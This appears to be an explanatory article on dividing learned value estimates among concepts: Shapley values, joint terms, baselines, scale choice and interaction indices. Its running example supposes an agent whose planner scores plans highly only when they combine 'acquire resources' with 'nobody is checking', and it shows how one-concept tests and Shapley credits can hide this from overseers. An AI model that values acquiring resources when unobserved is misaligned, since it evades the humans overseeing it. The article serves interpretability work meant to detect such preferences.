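# When concepts matter only together: non-additive interactions in learned value estimates

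## How a value estimate is divided among its ingredients

A learned value estimate is a number that a brain or machine assigns to a thought, plan, situation or text as a guess of how good it is, based on experience or training. For example, a film recommendation program learns from viewers' past ratings to predict how highly a viewer will rate a new film, given its genre, length and cast. These three features are the ingredients, and the program combines them into a single predicted rating.

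The idea is most exact in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, usually with later rewards counting for less. This total is seldom known, so agents learn to estimate it. For example, *ViVa* (2026) turns a video generator into a value estimator for a robot. The network takes in the robot's current observations and posture, and returns a forecast of its coming movements and a single number for how well the task is going.

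Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a much smaller case. A self-driving car navigates a town using road signs that each show a direction and a distance. Every move subtracts 1 from its reward and arrival adds 10. At the first junction the car is two moves from its goal, so the correct estimate is 8; at the next junction it is 9. The ingredients of the estimate are the direction and the distance on the sign.

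Suppose a planning system scores one plan far above its rivals. Its overseers will want to know what in the plan produced the score. The answer helps them predict which other plans the system will favour, and if the reason is a bad one, it gives engineers something to correct. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a human operator who must decide whether to trust an agent to control a fusion reactor. In such cases the ingredients of interest are often concepts, which are units of the agent's internal model of the world that can be present in or absent from a particular thought or plan.

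Credit for the estimate differs from credit for the result, as Beechey and colleagues show with noughts and crosses. Their agent plays a perfect opponent and every game ends in a draw, so the correct estimate is zero from every position. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent from completing a line. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the result, because an agent that could not see them might play elsewhere and lose. No square gets any credit for the estimate, because it would be zero whichever squares the agent could see.

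### Subset values and the meaning of "absent"

Dividing a value estimate among its ingredients requires knowing what the estimate would have been with some of them missing. The subset value v(S) is the estimate when only the ingredients in the set S are present and a baseline replaces the rest. Then v(all) is the ordinary estimate, and v(none) is the estimate for the baseline itself. The total credit to divide among the ingredients is v(all) − v(none).

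The baseline is needed because most value estimates have no natural way to represent an absent ingredient. A text can still be scored after a sentence is deleted, but a network with three inputs can't run on two. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing up predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the definition of v(S) is often the most consequential choice an analyst makes. The simplest option is to replace the missing ingredient with a default, such as zero, the average value, or a blurred version of an image. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent that never encountered such a placeholder in training has no reason to treat it as a sign that something is missing.

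The analyst can instead fill the gap left by the ingredient with many values from past data and average the resulting scores. If the filling ignores the ingredients still present, it can produce combinations that never occur, and the network's scores for these are hard to interpret. The analyst can avoid this by drawing values only from cases that match the ingredients present. For the car, the estimate is then 8.5 when neither part of the sign is known, midway between the values of the two junctions it visits. Knowing either part makes the estimate exact, because the car meets the right-hand arrow only when it is far from the goal.

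This second kind of averaging can give credit to an ingredient that the estimate never uses. If the estimate depends on only one ingredient but another tends to accompany it, knowing the second improves the guess about the first, so the second gets credit too. Some analysts consider this a fault, while others consider it a fair record of the information the ingredient carries.

Presence can also be defined by intervention. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal model in which the chosen variables are forced to their observed values and the absent variables take whatever values their causes give them. One example is how a student's chance of admission would change if someone set the family's income and the hours of tutoring.

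Different choices here can give different subset values for the same estimate and plan, and changing only the baseline can move all the credit from one ingredient to another.

### Additive estimates, interactions and joint terms

A value estimate is additive when each ingredient adds the same amount whatever else is present. In symbols, v(S) is v(none) plus a fixed weight for each member of S. For example, if genre adds half a star, it does so with any cast and at any length. In an additive estimate, the one obvious measure of an ingredient's contribution is its weight.

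The interaction of two ingredients measures how far a pair departs from this. For ingredients i and j it is

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none).

The interaction between i and j is the gain from having both, minus the gain from i alone and the gain from j alone. The baseline v(none) ends up with a plus sign because it is subtracted once in the first gain and added back in each of the other two. An interaction of zero means that the two contributions add. A positive interaction means that each concept raises the other's contribution, which can happen even when both lower the value. For example, two pieces of bad news that convey the same information interact positively, because the second does less harm after the first than it would alone.

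The formula above takes the empty set as its background. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the general version, in which some other set T of ingredients is present throughout:

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This number can vary with T, and can even change sign. Beechey and colleagues introduce the subject with an example in which it varies. A parliament has 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. Let v be 1 if the motion passes with the votes of the parties present and 0 if it fails. No party can pass the motion alone, but any two can, and so can all three. A, B and C could equally be three concepts in a plan that gets full marks if it contains at least two of them.

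When C is absent, the interaction of A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because together they form a majority and neither does alone. When C is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either of them can form a majority with C, which makes the other unnecessary. Whether A and B work well together therefore depends on whether C is present.

One can remove this dependence on background by giving every set of ingredients a number of its own. The joint term of a set S, m(S), is the part of the value that appears only when every member of S is present. Mathematicians know it as the Möbius coefficient and game theorists as the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is an alternating sum over all the subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set:

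m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of members of S. For a single ingredient this gives v(i) − v(none). For a pair it gives the interaction on the empty background. For three ingredients it is

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none).

In the parliament the joint terms come out as follows.

| Parties present | Value v | Joint term m |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
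| any one | 0 | 0 |
| any two | 1 | +1 |
| all three | 1 | −2 |

The −2 at the bottom corrects an overcount. When all three parties are present, so are all three pairs, and the pairs' joint terms add up to 3. The motion can pass only once, so the trio's joint term must be −2 to bring the total down to 1.

That correction works for any assignment of values to subsets. In general, v(S) equals the sum of the joint terms of all subsets of S, including S itself, where the empty set contributes v(none). This holds because, when each joint term is written out using its alternating formula, every v(T) for a T strictly inside S appears equally often with a plus and with a minus, leaving only v(S). The joint terms are also the only numbers that satisfy this for every S. Given v(none), the value of each single ingredient fixes its joint term, the value of each pair then fixes the pair's term, and so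 on for larger sets.

Joint terms also explain why the interaction between two ingredients can change with the background. The interaction of A and B when C is present is m(AB) + m(ABC), here 1 − 2 = −1. In general, the interaction of two ingredients on a background T is the sum of the joint terms of all sets made up of the pair plus zero or more members of T. A pair therefore has the same interaction on every background only if no larger set containing the pair has a nonzero joint term.

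An exact division of the value among n ingredients has 2^n − 1 terms besides v(none), which is seven terms for three ingredients, 1,023 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Computing them all requires scoring the plan with every possible subset of its ingredients. Even when that is feasible for twenty ingredients, a person who wants to know which concept mattered has more than a million terms to interpret.

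### The Shapley value

The usual way to assign one number to each ingredient is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. If the ingredients are added to the baseline one at a time, in some order, each can raise or lower the running total. An ingredient's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

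As a formula, the Shapley value of ingredient i is a weighted sum over every set S that leaves i out:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is what i adds to the value of S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways, the remaining ingredients can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders in total.

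In the parliament, whichever party arrives second turns a failing motion into a passing one, so it gets the full credit of 1. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The party with 2 seats gets as much as each party with 49 because any two parties can pass a motion, so all three have equal voting power.

Shapley proved that only one rule for crediting single ingredients, now called the Shapley value, satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(all) − v(none). Symmetry requires equal credit for two ingredients that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for an ingredient that never changes the value of any set it joins. Linearity requires that when an estimate is a weighted sum of other estimates, an ingredient's credits combine with the same weights. For example,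 if a plan's score is a comfort score plus twice a safety score, an ingredient's credit for the plan is its credit for comfort plus twice its credit for safety.

Most of the proof is already in the joint terms. Take a toy subset value that is 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, ingredients outside T get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal credit, and by efficiency their credits add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|. But any subset value at all, measured from its baseline, is a weighted sum of toy values of this kind, and the weights are the joint terms. Linearity then fixes the credits for every case:

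φ(i) = the sum, over every set T that contains i, of m(T)/|T|.

The Shapley value splits each joint term equally among the members of its set. This follows directly from the orderings, because a joint term enters the running total when the last member of its set arrives, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. Party A therefore gets half of its joint term with B, half of its joint term with C, and a third of the three-way term, −2, for a total of 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

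The dummy axiom does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. A rule that gives every ingredient an equal share of the total, whatever the ingredient does, satisfies these three axioms and breaks the dummy axiom. The mistake may come from Shapley's original list, reproduced in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* under *Shapley value*, which did have only three axioms. But its efficiency axiom was stronger. It gave the whole value to any set of players that alone determines the value of every coalition, which leaves nothing for the dummies.

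The uniqueness result shows that, for a given v, anyone who accepts the four axioms must accept the equal split, but this does not make the equal split a fact about the estimate. One could give up linearity and instead divide each joint term in proportion to what its members are worth alone. The result also does not carry over when credit goes to sets of ingredients as well as to single ones, because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, several interaction indices satisfy the natural extensions of the four axioms.

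Different value estimates can also have the same Shapley values. An additive estimate in which A, B and C are each worth 1/3 gives them the same credits as the parliament does. Removing C lowers the additive estimate by 1/3 but leaves the parliament's value at 1. Then removing B lowers the additive estimate by another 1/3, while the parliament's value drops to 0. An engineer who used the credits to predict the effect of removing a concept would be right about the additive estimate but wrong about the parliament.

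The exact average is also hard to compute because it requires v for every subset. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty ingredients. Beyond that, analysts usually average over a random sample of orders, which gives the right answer on average, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

### Superadditive and convex

People who say that some concepts are worth more together than apart often mean one of two easily confused conditions, superadditivity or convexity. Both measure value from the baseline, so v(none) = 0. A subset value is superadditive if any two sets with no member in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. It is convex if the amount an ingredient adds never shrinks when more ingredients are already present. *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023), lecture notes on a 1971 paper by Shapley, lists an equivalent form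 of convexity: every pairwise interaction is zero or positive, whatever other ingredients are present.

Convexity implies superadditivity. If the members of T are added to S one at a time, convexity ensures that each adds at least as much as it would have added without S, so T as a whole adds at least its own value. The converse fails, and the parliament is a counterexample. It is superadditive because two separate groups of parties never lose value by combining, but it is not convex because the interaction of A and B is −1 when C is present. Superadditivity compares groups with no other ingredients present, so it still allows a pair to interact negatively when a third ingredient is present.

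Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, worked out how large the gap is for three players. If the values are rescaled so that each player alone is worth 0 and all three together are worth 1, a superadditive game is convex exactly when its two most valuable pairs are worth at most 1 in total. In the parliament, those pairs are worth 2 in total. Dehez and Pacini then considered superadditive games in which the total can be divided so that every group gets at least its own worth. With all pair values treated as equally likely, only 30% of these games were convex. The parliament is not even in this wider class, because 1 cannot be divided among three parties so that every pair gets 1.

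A game with no negative joint terms is always convex, but a convex game can have negative joint terms. Take a three-player game rescaled so that each player alone is worth 0 and all three together are worth 1. If every pair is worth 1/2, the trio's joint term is −1/2, but no pair has a negative interaction on any background. A negative joint term is therefore weak evidence that ingredients get in each other's way. Showing that they do requires examining the interaction itself on a stated background.

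## A plan that is attractive only when two ingredients are both present

Suppose an agent's planner proposes plans and a learned value estimate scores them. Two concepts may appear in a plan: R, "acquire resources", and E, "nobody is checking". A plan with neither concept scores 0. A plan with only R also scores 0, and so does a plan with only E, but a plan with both scores 10. Writing RE for the set that contains both concepts, the subset values are

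v(none) = 0, v(R) = 0, v(E) = 0, v(RE) = 10.

The example leaves out how the agent got these values and what each plan involves, because neither matters here. With two concepts, every calculation takes a line or two, but the question "which concept made the plan attractive?" already has several answers.

### Four answers from the same four numbers

Adding R alone to the baseline changes the value by v(R) − v(none) = 0, and adding E alone also changes it by 0. By this test, neither concept has an effect.

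Another way to assign credit is to start from the full plan and remove one concept. Removing R lowers the score from 10 to 0, so R seems to be worth 10. The same is true of E. The two credits then add up to 20, although the full plan scores only 10.

The Shapley value averages each concept's contribution over the two possible orders. In either order, the first concept adds 0 and the second adds 10, so R and E each get (0 + 10)/2 = 5. With only two concepts, the Shapley value is the average of what a concept adds alone and what the full plan loses without it.

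The joint terms instead give all the credit to the combination of R and E. The terms for R and E alone are both 0, and the term for the pair is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10.

All four answers are arithmetically correct, and they differ because each is the answer to a different question. Practical methods for explaining predictions also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for R and E, at least until someone specifies what the answer will be used for.

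### Three games with the same Shapley values

Here are three value estimates that all give the full plan a score of 10.

| Game | v(R) | v(E) | v(RE) | Shapley values of R and E | Joint term | Loss from removing one concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 | +10 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | −10 | 0 |
| Five each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 5 |

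The reason for the match is visible in the formula. With two ingredients and a baseline of 0, R's Shapley value is

φ(R) = ½ [v(RE) + v(R) − v(E)].

The credits depend on the values of the single concepts only through the difference between them. If each concept alone is worth x, both credits are 5 whatever x is, but the joint term is 10 − 2x. The joint term is therefore 10 if x is 0, −10 if x is 10, and 90 if x is −40.

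*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) illustrates redundancy with the either-suffices game, in which the players are two AI models that give identical responses and the value is 1 if at least one of them is available. Each model gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though removing either one alone would leave the value at 1. The 1/2 is defensible, since efficiency requires the two Shapley values to sum to 1 and the models are interchangeable, but it doesn't measure how much value would be lost by removing one model.

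In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that when an estimate is additive, Shapley values computed with a suitable baseline recover exactly what each ingredient contributes. So in the five-each game, a reader can take "5" to mean that R adds 5 to any plan. They also prove that Shapley values alone can't reveal that an estimate isn't additive, as the parliament example showed.

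Bordt and von Luxburg trained four kinds of predictor on four small data sets and measured the average size of the sets that carried the joint terms. The amount of interaction varied widely. Additive models predicted fairly well, though on the more complex data sets a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar known cases, had very strong interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. So learned predictors often contain large joint terms, and not always because the task requires them. These models predicted things like income and credit risk, and an agent's value estimates may differ.

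Bordt and von Luxburg also found that noise can make smaller sets of features appear to have effects of their own when only a joint term is present. They saw this when they used too few random samples to estimate the subset values of a checkerboard function, whose value comes entirely from one joint term. For a three-way term, the false effects vanished with enough data. For a seven-way term, they could reliably detect the interaction but not measure it precisely.

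Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, instead sort the ingredients into groups and credit each group as a unit. Their method looks for the grouping whose values add up most closely to the total, with a penalty for each pair it puts in the same group. If R and E stay separate, their values add up to 0 in the both-needed game and 20 in the either-suffices game, missing the total by 10 each time. Unless the penalty is very heavy, the method merges them in both games, but it keeps them apart in the five-each game. Both merged groups are worth 10, but the method also reports the group's value minus the sum of its members' values, which is +10 when both ingredients are needed and −10 when either suffices.

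On bike rental data with ten features, this gave a readable explanation of one high forecast: it was a dry and fairly warm winter day, and it was a Saturday with little wind. Plain Shapley values listed winter and humidity as reasons for high demand and the mild temperature as a reason against it. The full set of joint terms had 751 nonzero entries.

### Why 5 and 5, and not 9 and 1

Game theorists have another way to divide a total, which requires less than Shapley's axioms do. A division is in the core if it hands out the whole total and gives every group of players at least what it could get by itself. The idea comes from economics, where a division outside the core is unstable because some group would do better to leave. Concepts can't leave a plan, but the condition still makes sense as a minimum because no concept should get less credit than it would earn alone.

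For R and E, the core contains every pair of credits with x(R) ≥ 0, x(E) ≥ 0 and x(R) + x(E) = 10, including splits of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 10 and 0. In the five-each game, the core contains only the split of 5 and 5. In the either-suffices game, the core is empty because each concept would have to get at least 10 out of a total of 10. The core therefore differs across the three games, while the Shapley value is the same in all of them, but the core doesn't always give a single number for each concept. For two ingredients, the length of the range of possible credits equals the joint term.

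Symmetry selects 5 and 5 from that range. Exchanging R and E leaves the four subset values unchanged, so the two concepts must receive equal credit. Efficiency only fixes the total at 10. The dummy axiom doesn't apply because neither concept is a dummy, and linearity doesn't constrain the split because it relates the credits in different estimates, and there is only one estimate here.

The case for accepting symmetry is less clear. Shapley thought it unsuitable for games whose players differ in ways that the values don't record, such as skill in bargaining, and in his doctoral thesis he gave the players weights. The weighted Shapley value divides each joint term in proportion to its members' weights. If R has weight 3 and E has weight 1, R gets 7.5 and E gets 2.5. By choosing the weights, an analyst can produce any split in which both shares are positive. Concepts don't bargain, so the weights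 would need some other justification. An engineer might give more weight to the concept that is easier to change by retraining. That could be sensible, but the weights would then reflect the engineer's options, not the agent's values.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet showed in 1987 which axioms lead to the weighted version. Casajus (2019), in *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values*, explains that they replaced symmetry with two conditions unrelated to it and kept the other axioms. Casajus prefers to weaken symmetry. One of his weaker versions requires only that mutually dependent players, who produce nothing without each other, get credits of the same sign. For R and E, that rules out credits of 12 and −2 but allows 9 and 1.

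The equal split also looks less natural when concepts come in degrees. A plan may involve more or fewer resources, and the agent may be more or less confident that nobody is checking. Suppose r and e measure these on a scale from 0 to 1, and the value is 10 × r × e². When r and e are each either 0 or 1, this gives the original scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10. In between, the score responds more strongly to e. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides a joint term by moving from the baseline to the full plan in small steps and crediting each ingredient with the gains from its own steps. As the steps become very small, R's credit approaches the integral of 10t² from 0 to 1, which is 10/3, and E's approaches the integral of 20t², which is 20/3.

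Belahcen and Mussard use nearly the same function and call the equal split biased because it never reaches the 1/3 and 2/3 shares that their path gives. This can't show which rule is right, because those shares come from the path rule itself. The comparison does show that two estimates with the same four subset values can reach 10 by different routes, and that the Shapley value doesn't depend on the route. If the value is 10 × r × e, which is the expected score when the two concepts are independently present with probabilities r and e, the path rule also gives 5 and 5.

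In credit scoring, the choice between the two rules changed how the features ranked by credit for 17 of 138 loan applicants (12.3%). For one applicant, Belahcen and Mussard compared how the rules divide the joint term for having a checking account and a good credit history. The equal split gave each feature 0.066, while the path rule gave the checking account 0.114 and the credit history 0.018.

### A concept that is aversive alone and earns positive credit

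Now suppose R is mildly attractive by itself and E is mildly aversive:

v(none) = 0, v(R) = 2, v(E) = −1, v(RE) = 10.

R alone adds 2 and E alone adds −1. Removing R from the full plan lowers its value by 10 − (−1) = 11, and removing E lowers it by 10 − 2 = 8. The Shapley values are therefore (2 + 11)/2 = 6.5 for R and (−1 + 8)/2 = 3.5 for E. The joint term is 10 − 2 − (−1) = 9. Each Shapley value is the concept's value alone plus half of the joint term, which is 2 + 4.5 for R and −1 + 4.5 for E.

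By itself, the thought that nobody is checking puts the agent off, since a plan with only E scores below a plan with neither concept. E's credit is +3.5 because E makes R much more attractive, though someone who sees that number could conclude that the agent likes the thought of nobody checking. As long as R alone is worth 2 and the pair is worth 10, E's credit stays positive until the value of E alone falls to −8. The core allows E any credit from −1 to 8, so it doesn't settle whether E counts for or against the plan.

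A concept's effects can also cancel in its Shapley value. If v(R) = −5, v(E) = 5 and v(RE) = 10, R's Shapley value is ½ (10 − 5 − 5) = 0, yet adding R lowers the score of an otherwise empty plan by 5 and raises the score of a plan that contains E by 5. The dummy axiom guarantees zero credit for a concept that never matters, but Bordt and von Luxburg warn that a concept with zero credit can still matter.

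### If nobody was checking to begin with

In the calculations so far, the baseline scene contained neither R nor E. An analyst might instead take as the baseline the situation the agent is usually in, and suppose that nobody is checking there either. Replacing E with its baseline version then changes nothing. In the original example the subset values become

v(none) = 0, v(R) = 10, v(E) = 0, v(RE) = 10.

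Adding R, removing R, computing Shapley values and looking at joint terms now all give R the full 10, and E is a dummy. If the agent is already acquiring resources in the baseline scene, E gets all 10. The agent, the plan and the plan's score are the same in every case.

The credit can also shift gradually. Suppose the analyst averages over past scenes, and E holds in a fraction p of them while R holds in none. Then v(R) = 10p, because a fraction p of the scenes where R is added are unchecked, and the other values don't change. The Shapley values are 5 + 5p for R and 5 − 5p for E. If nobody was checking in 80% of past scenes, R gets 9 and E gets 1. If an overseer started checking more often, E's credit would rise in later explanations, even though the agent valued everything as before.

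*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains the output of networks that predict physical quantities such as heat, recommends reporting the baseline with every explanation because "different baselines answer different questions". In its tests on two physics problems, an explainer that used zero as its baseline and one that used the average were about equally faithful, each judged against its own reference, so accuracy doesn't show which baseline is right. There is usually no neutral default either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about tabular data, where choosing zero, the mean or the median can change which features get the credit.

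Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the different ways of setting up the calculation make Shapley's uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models. That is slightly overstated, since the theorem still applies once the subset values are fixed. They propose Baseline Shapley, in which absent features take their values from one explicit reference input, and prove a uniqueness result for it. The analyst still has to pick the reference, and for R and E the choice depends on what the analyst wants to compare the plan with. To explain why the agent chose this plan over yesterday's, for example, the natural baseline is yesterday's plan.

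### The same ranking on three scales

Every measure of credit so far relies on differences between scores, which depend on the scale. Suppose instead that a plan scores 1 with neither concept, 2 with R, 5 with E and 10 with both. Then R doubles the score and E multiplies it by five.

| Scale | Neither | R | E | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | +4 |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
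| −1 / score | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

All three rows rank the plans in the same order, but the joint effect of R and E is greater than the sum of their separate effects in raw units, equal to it in logarithms, and smaller on the last scale. If the agent uses its scores only to pick the highest-scoring plan, it makes the same choices on all three scales, so its behaviour cannot settle whether R and E interact.

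The case is different when the score estimates expected reward, as in reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises expected reward also compares gambles. It might have to choose between two coin flips. The first gives either the plan with both concepts or the plan with neither, and the second gives either the plan with only R or the plan with only E. In raw units the first is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 and the second (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, so the agent takes the first. An agent that averaged logarithms would be indifferent, and one that averaged the values in the last row would take the second. The difference in expected reward between the two gambles is always half the interaction, so the sign of the interaction shows which gamble a maximiser of expected reward prefers. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the sign.

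Psychologists met the same difficulty decades ago. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered memory studies that measure the probability of a correct response. He argued that this probability is interesting only insofar as it reflects something underlying, such as memory strength, and that researchers must specify how the probability depends on that underlying quantity before interpreting an interaction. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, add that interactions can appear or disappear when a scale has a floor or a ceiling.

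A floor could produce the original example. Suppose the agent keeps a hidden tally that starts at −10 and rises by 10 for each concept. The tally is −10 with neither concept, 0 with either one alone and 10 with both, which is additive. If the reported score replaces negative tallies with 0, it is 0 with neither concept, 0 with either one alone and 10 with both. R and E then interact in the reported score but not in the tally. If the agent acts on the reported score, the interaction affects its actions.

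### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Some interactions remain after any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. With two concepts, a strictly increasing rescaling can remove the interaction exactly when each concept moves the score in the same direction (up, down or not at all) whether or not the other concept is present. Such a rescaling can stretch or shrink an effect, but it can't change the effect's direction.

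The values 1, 2, 5 and 10 pass this test because each concept always raises the score. The original example fails because E has no effect without R but raises the score with R, so the interaction stays positive under every increasing rescaling. The either-suffices game also fails, and its interaction is negative under every such rescaling. The five-each game is additive on some scales but not others. For example, squaring its scores gives an interaction of 100 − 25 − 25 + 0 = 50.

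The standard rule in psychology for when rescaling can remove an interaction is slightly too broad. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states it for a graph with one line for each level of a factor. If the lines don't cross, some monotonic change of scale removes the interaction. In the original example, the lines for plans with and without E start together at 0 and then separate. They never cross, but no strictly increasing rescaling can make them parallel.

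In the variant where E is aversive alone, E and R have a crossing interaction. E lowers the score from 0 to −1 without R and raises it from 2 to 10 with R. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, describes a similar case, where a genetic factor raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. The effect changes direction on every scale. Such a change is harder to establish from noisy measurements, and the paper reports that one of its own conditions for scale-independence is not robust to outliers.

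### Learning a scale on which the concepts add up

Jialai She's *Beyond Additivity* (2025) addresses the dependence on scale with a method called sparse isotonic Shapley regression. It fits an increasing (isotonic) function T and one credit per ingredient so that, across all subsets S, T(v(S)) is as close as possible to the sum of the credits in S. The analyst doesn't have to guess a formula for T. To make the solution sparse, the analyst limits how many ingredients can have nonzero credit. If T leaves the values unchanged and there is no such limit, the credits are the ordinary Shapley values. Otherwise, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best increasing T with the credits fixed, then improves the credits with T fixed, keeping the largest and setting the rest to zero.

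The values 1, 2, 5 and 10 have an exact solution of this kind. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0, 1, 4 and 9, and T(x) = log(1 + x) turns these into log 1, log 2, log 5 and log 10. The transformed values are additive because log 2 + log 5 = log 10. The original example has no such solution. The method requires T(0) = 0, and each concept alone is worth 0, so additivity would require T(10) = 0 + 0 = 0. This is impossible because T is strictly increasing.

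In simulations with ten features and six distortions of the scale, the method recovered a close match to the true T each time. One test on real data predicted Boston house prices and measured the value of a set of features in two ways, by the model's squared error and by an exponential function of that error. Ordinary Shapley values changed a lot between the two. Distance to employment centres went from a minor feature to the leading one, and several features got negative credit. The new method gave nearly the same credits both times. But the exponential version ranks the subsets exactly as the squared error does, so a method that can learn any increasing rescaling will give the same answer to both almost by construction. The stability of the credits therefore doesn't show that they are right.

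A test on prostate cancer data is better evidence because its results can be checked against standard statistical procedures for choosing variables. Ordinary Shapley values ranked one clinical sign third in importance for predicting tumour volume, with more than 10% of the total. The new method gave it almost no importance, and so did the standard procedures. But the method has trouble with many features and noisy values. In simulations with 20 features at the highest noise level, it found only 65% of the relevant features on average.

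She's method assumes that when effects don't add up, the cause is usually a distorted scale. That may be reasonable for the cases tested, in which v measures how well a whole model predicts a data set. None of the tests involved an agent or the score of a single plan. If an agent's scores estimate expected reward, the method would turn an interaction of +4 into 0 and hide the agent's real preference between gambles. She accepts that some interactions are genuine and suggests adding joint terms on the rescaled scale, but leaves this to future work because of the computation required.

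### What a reader of single-concept values would miss

As with the parliament, Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of removing a concept. An overseer who knows only that R and E each have a credit of 5 can't tell whether removing one of them will eliminate all of the plan's appeal, half of it or none, because that depends on which of the three games describes the agent.

Testing the concepts one at a time has a different weakness. It would show that the original agent is indifferent both to acquiring resources and to whether anyone is checking. It would show that the uneven agent slightly likes resources and slightly dislikes going unchecked, which an overseer might even find reassuring. Neither result would reveal a plan worth 10. An overseer with two suspect concepts can score all four combinations, state the baseline and the scale, and avoid dividing credit between the concepts.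 With 50 concepts there are 1,225 pairs to test, and testing them all would still miss a value that appears only when three concepts are present together.

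## Three small games on which interaction measures disagree

An interaction index assigns credit to single concepts and to sets of concepts, usually up to a size limit k. With k = 2, twenty concepts get 20 individual credits and 190 pair credits. The index is a compromise between the full list of joint terms, which soon gets too long to read, and Shapley values, which don't show interactions separately.

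Pair credits can show interactions that single credits do not. Tsai and colleagues computed them for a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, the words "Never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive verdict, but the pair had a credit of +0.818.

Analysts have not settled on one interaction index. Across three small games, the leading proposals differ on the size of a pair's credit, whether it is zero, and even its sign.

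### Why the four axioms no longer pick out one rule

The four Shapley axioms extend to sets. Linearity is unchanged. Symmetry requires that if two ingredients always add the same amount, swapping one for the other in a set does not change the set's credit. The dummy axiom gives zero credit to any set containing an ingredient that never changes the value. Efficiency requires the credits of all sets up to size k to add up to v(all) − v(none).

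For single ingredients, the uniqueness proof relied on toy estimates that are worth 1 when every member of a set T is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose T has three members and k = 2. The dummy axiom rules out credit for any set that reaches outside T. Symmetry gives every single member of T the same credit a, and every pair the same credit b. Efficiency then requires

3a + 3b = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds for a = 0 and b = 1/3, for a = 1/3 and b = 0, and for a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. With k = 1, a was the only unknown, and efficiency fixed it at 1/3.

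The four axioms are now weak enough to allow the solution a = 1/3 and b = 0. A rule that gives every ingredient its Shapley value and every pair zero, whatever the estimate, satisfies all of them, so a useful index needs some further requirement.

### What each proposal adds

The building block of every proposal is the interaction of a set S on a background T, which generalises the four-term formula for pairs:

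I(S | T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T with L), summed over all subsets L of S.

On the empty background, I(S | T) is the joint term m(S). *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad family of indices that average I(S | T) over all backgrounds T, with weights that depend only on how many ingredients T contains. Most of the disagreement in the three games comes from differences in these weights.

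Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, kept linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom and added a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the credit of the pair i and j is i's credit when j is always present minus i's credit when j is always absent. Larger sets get their credit by repeating the step. If single ingredients have their Shapley values, the result is the Shapley interaction index:

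The Shapley interaction index of a set S is SII(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × I(S | T), summed over all sets T of players outside S.

SII(S) is the sum of the joint terms m(U), each divided by |U| − |S| + 1, over every set U that contains S. For a pair, SII gives every background size the same total weight.

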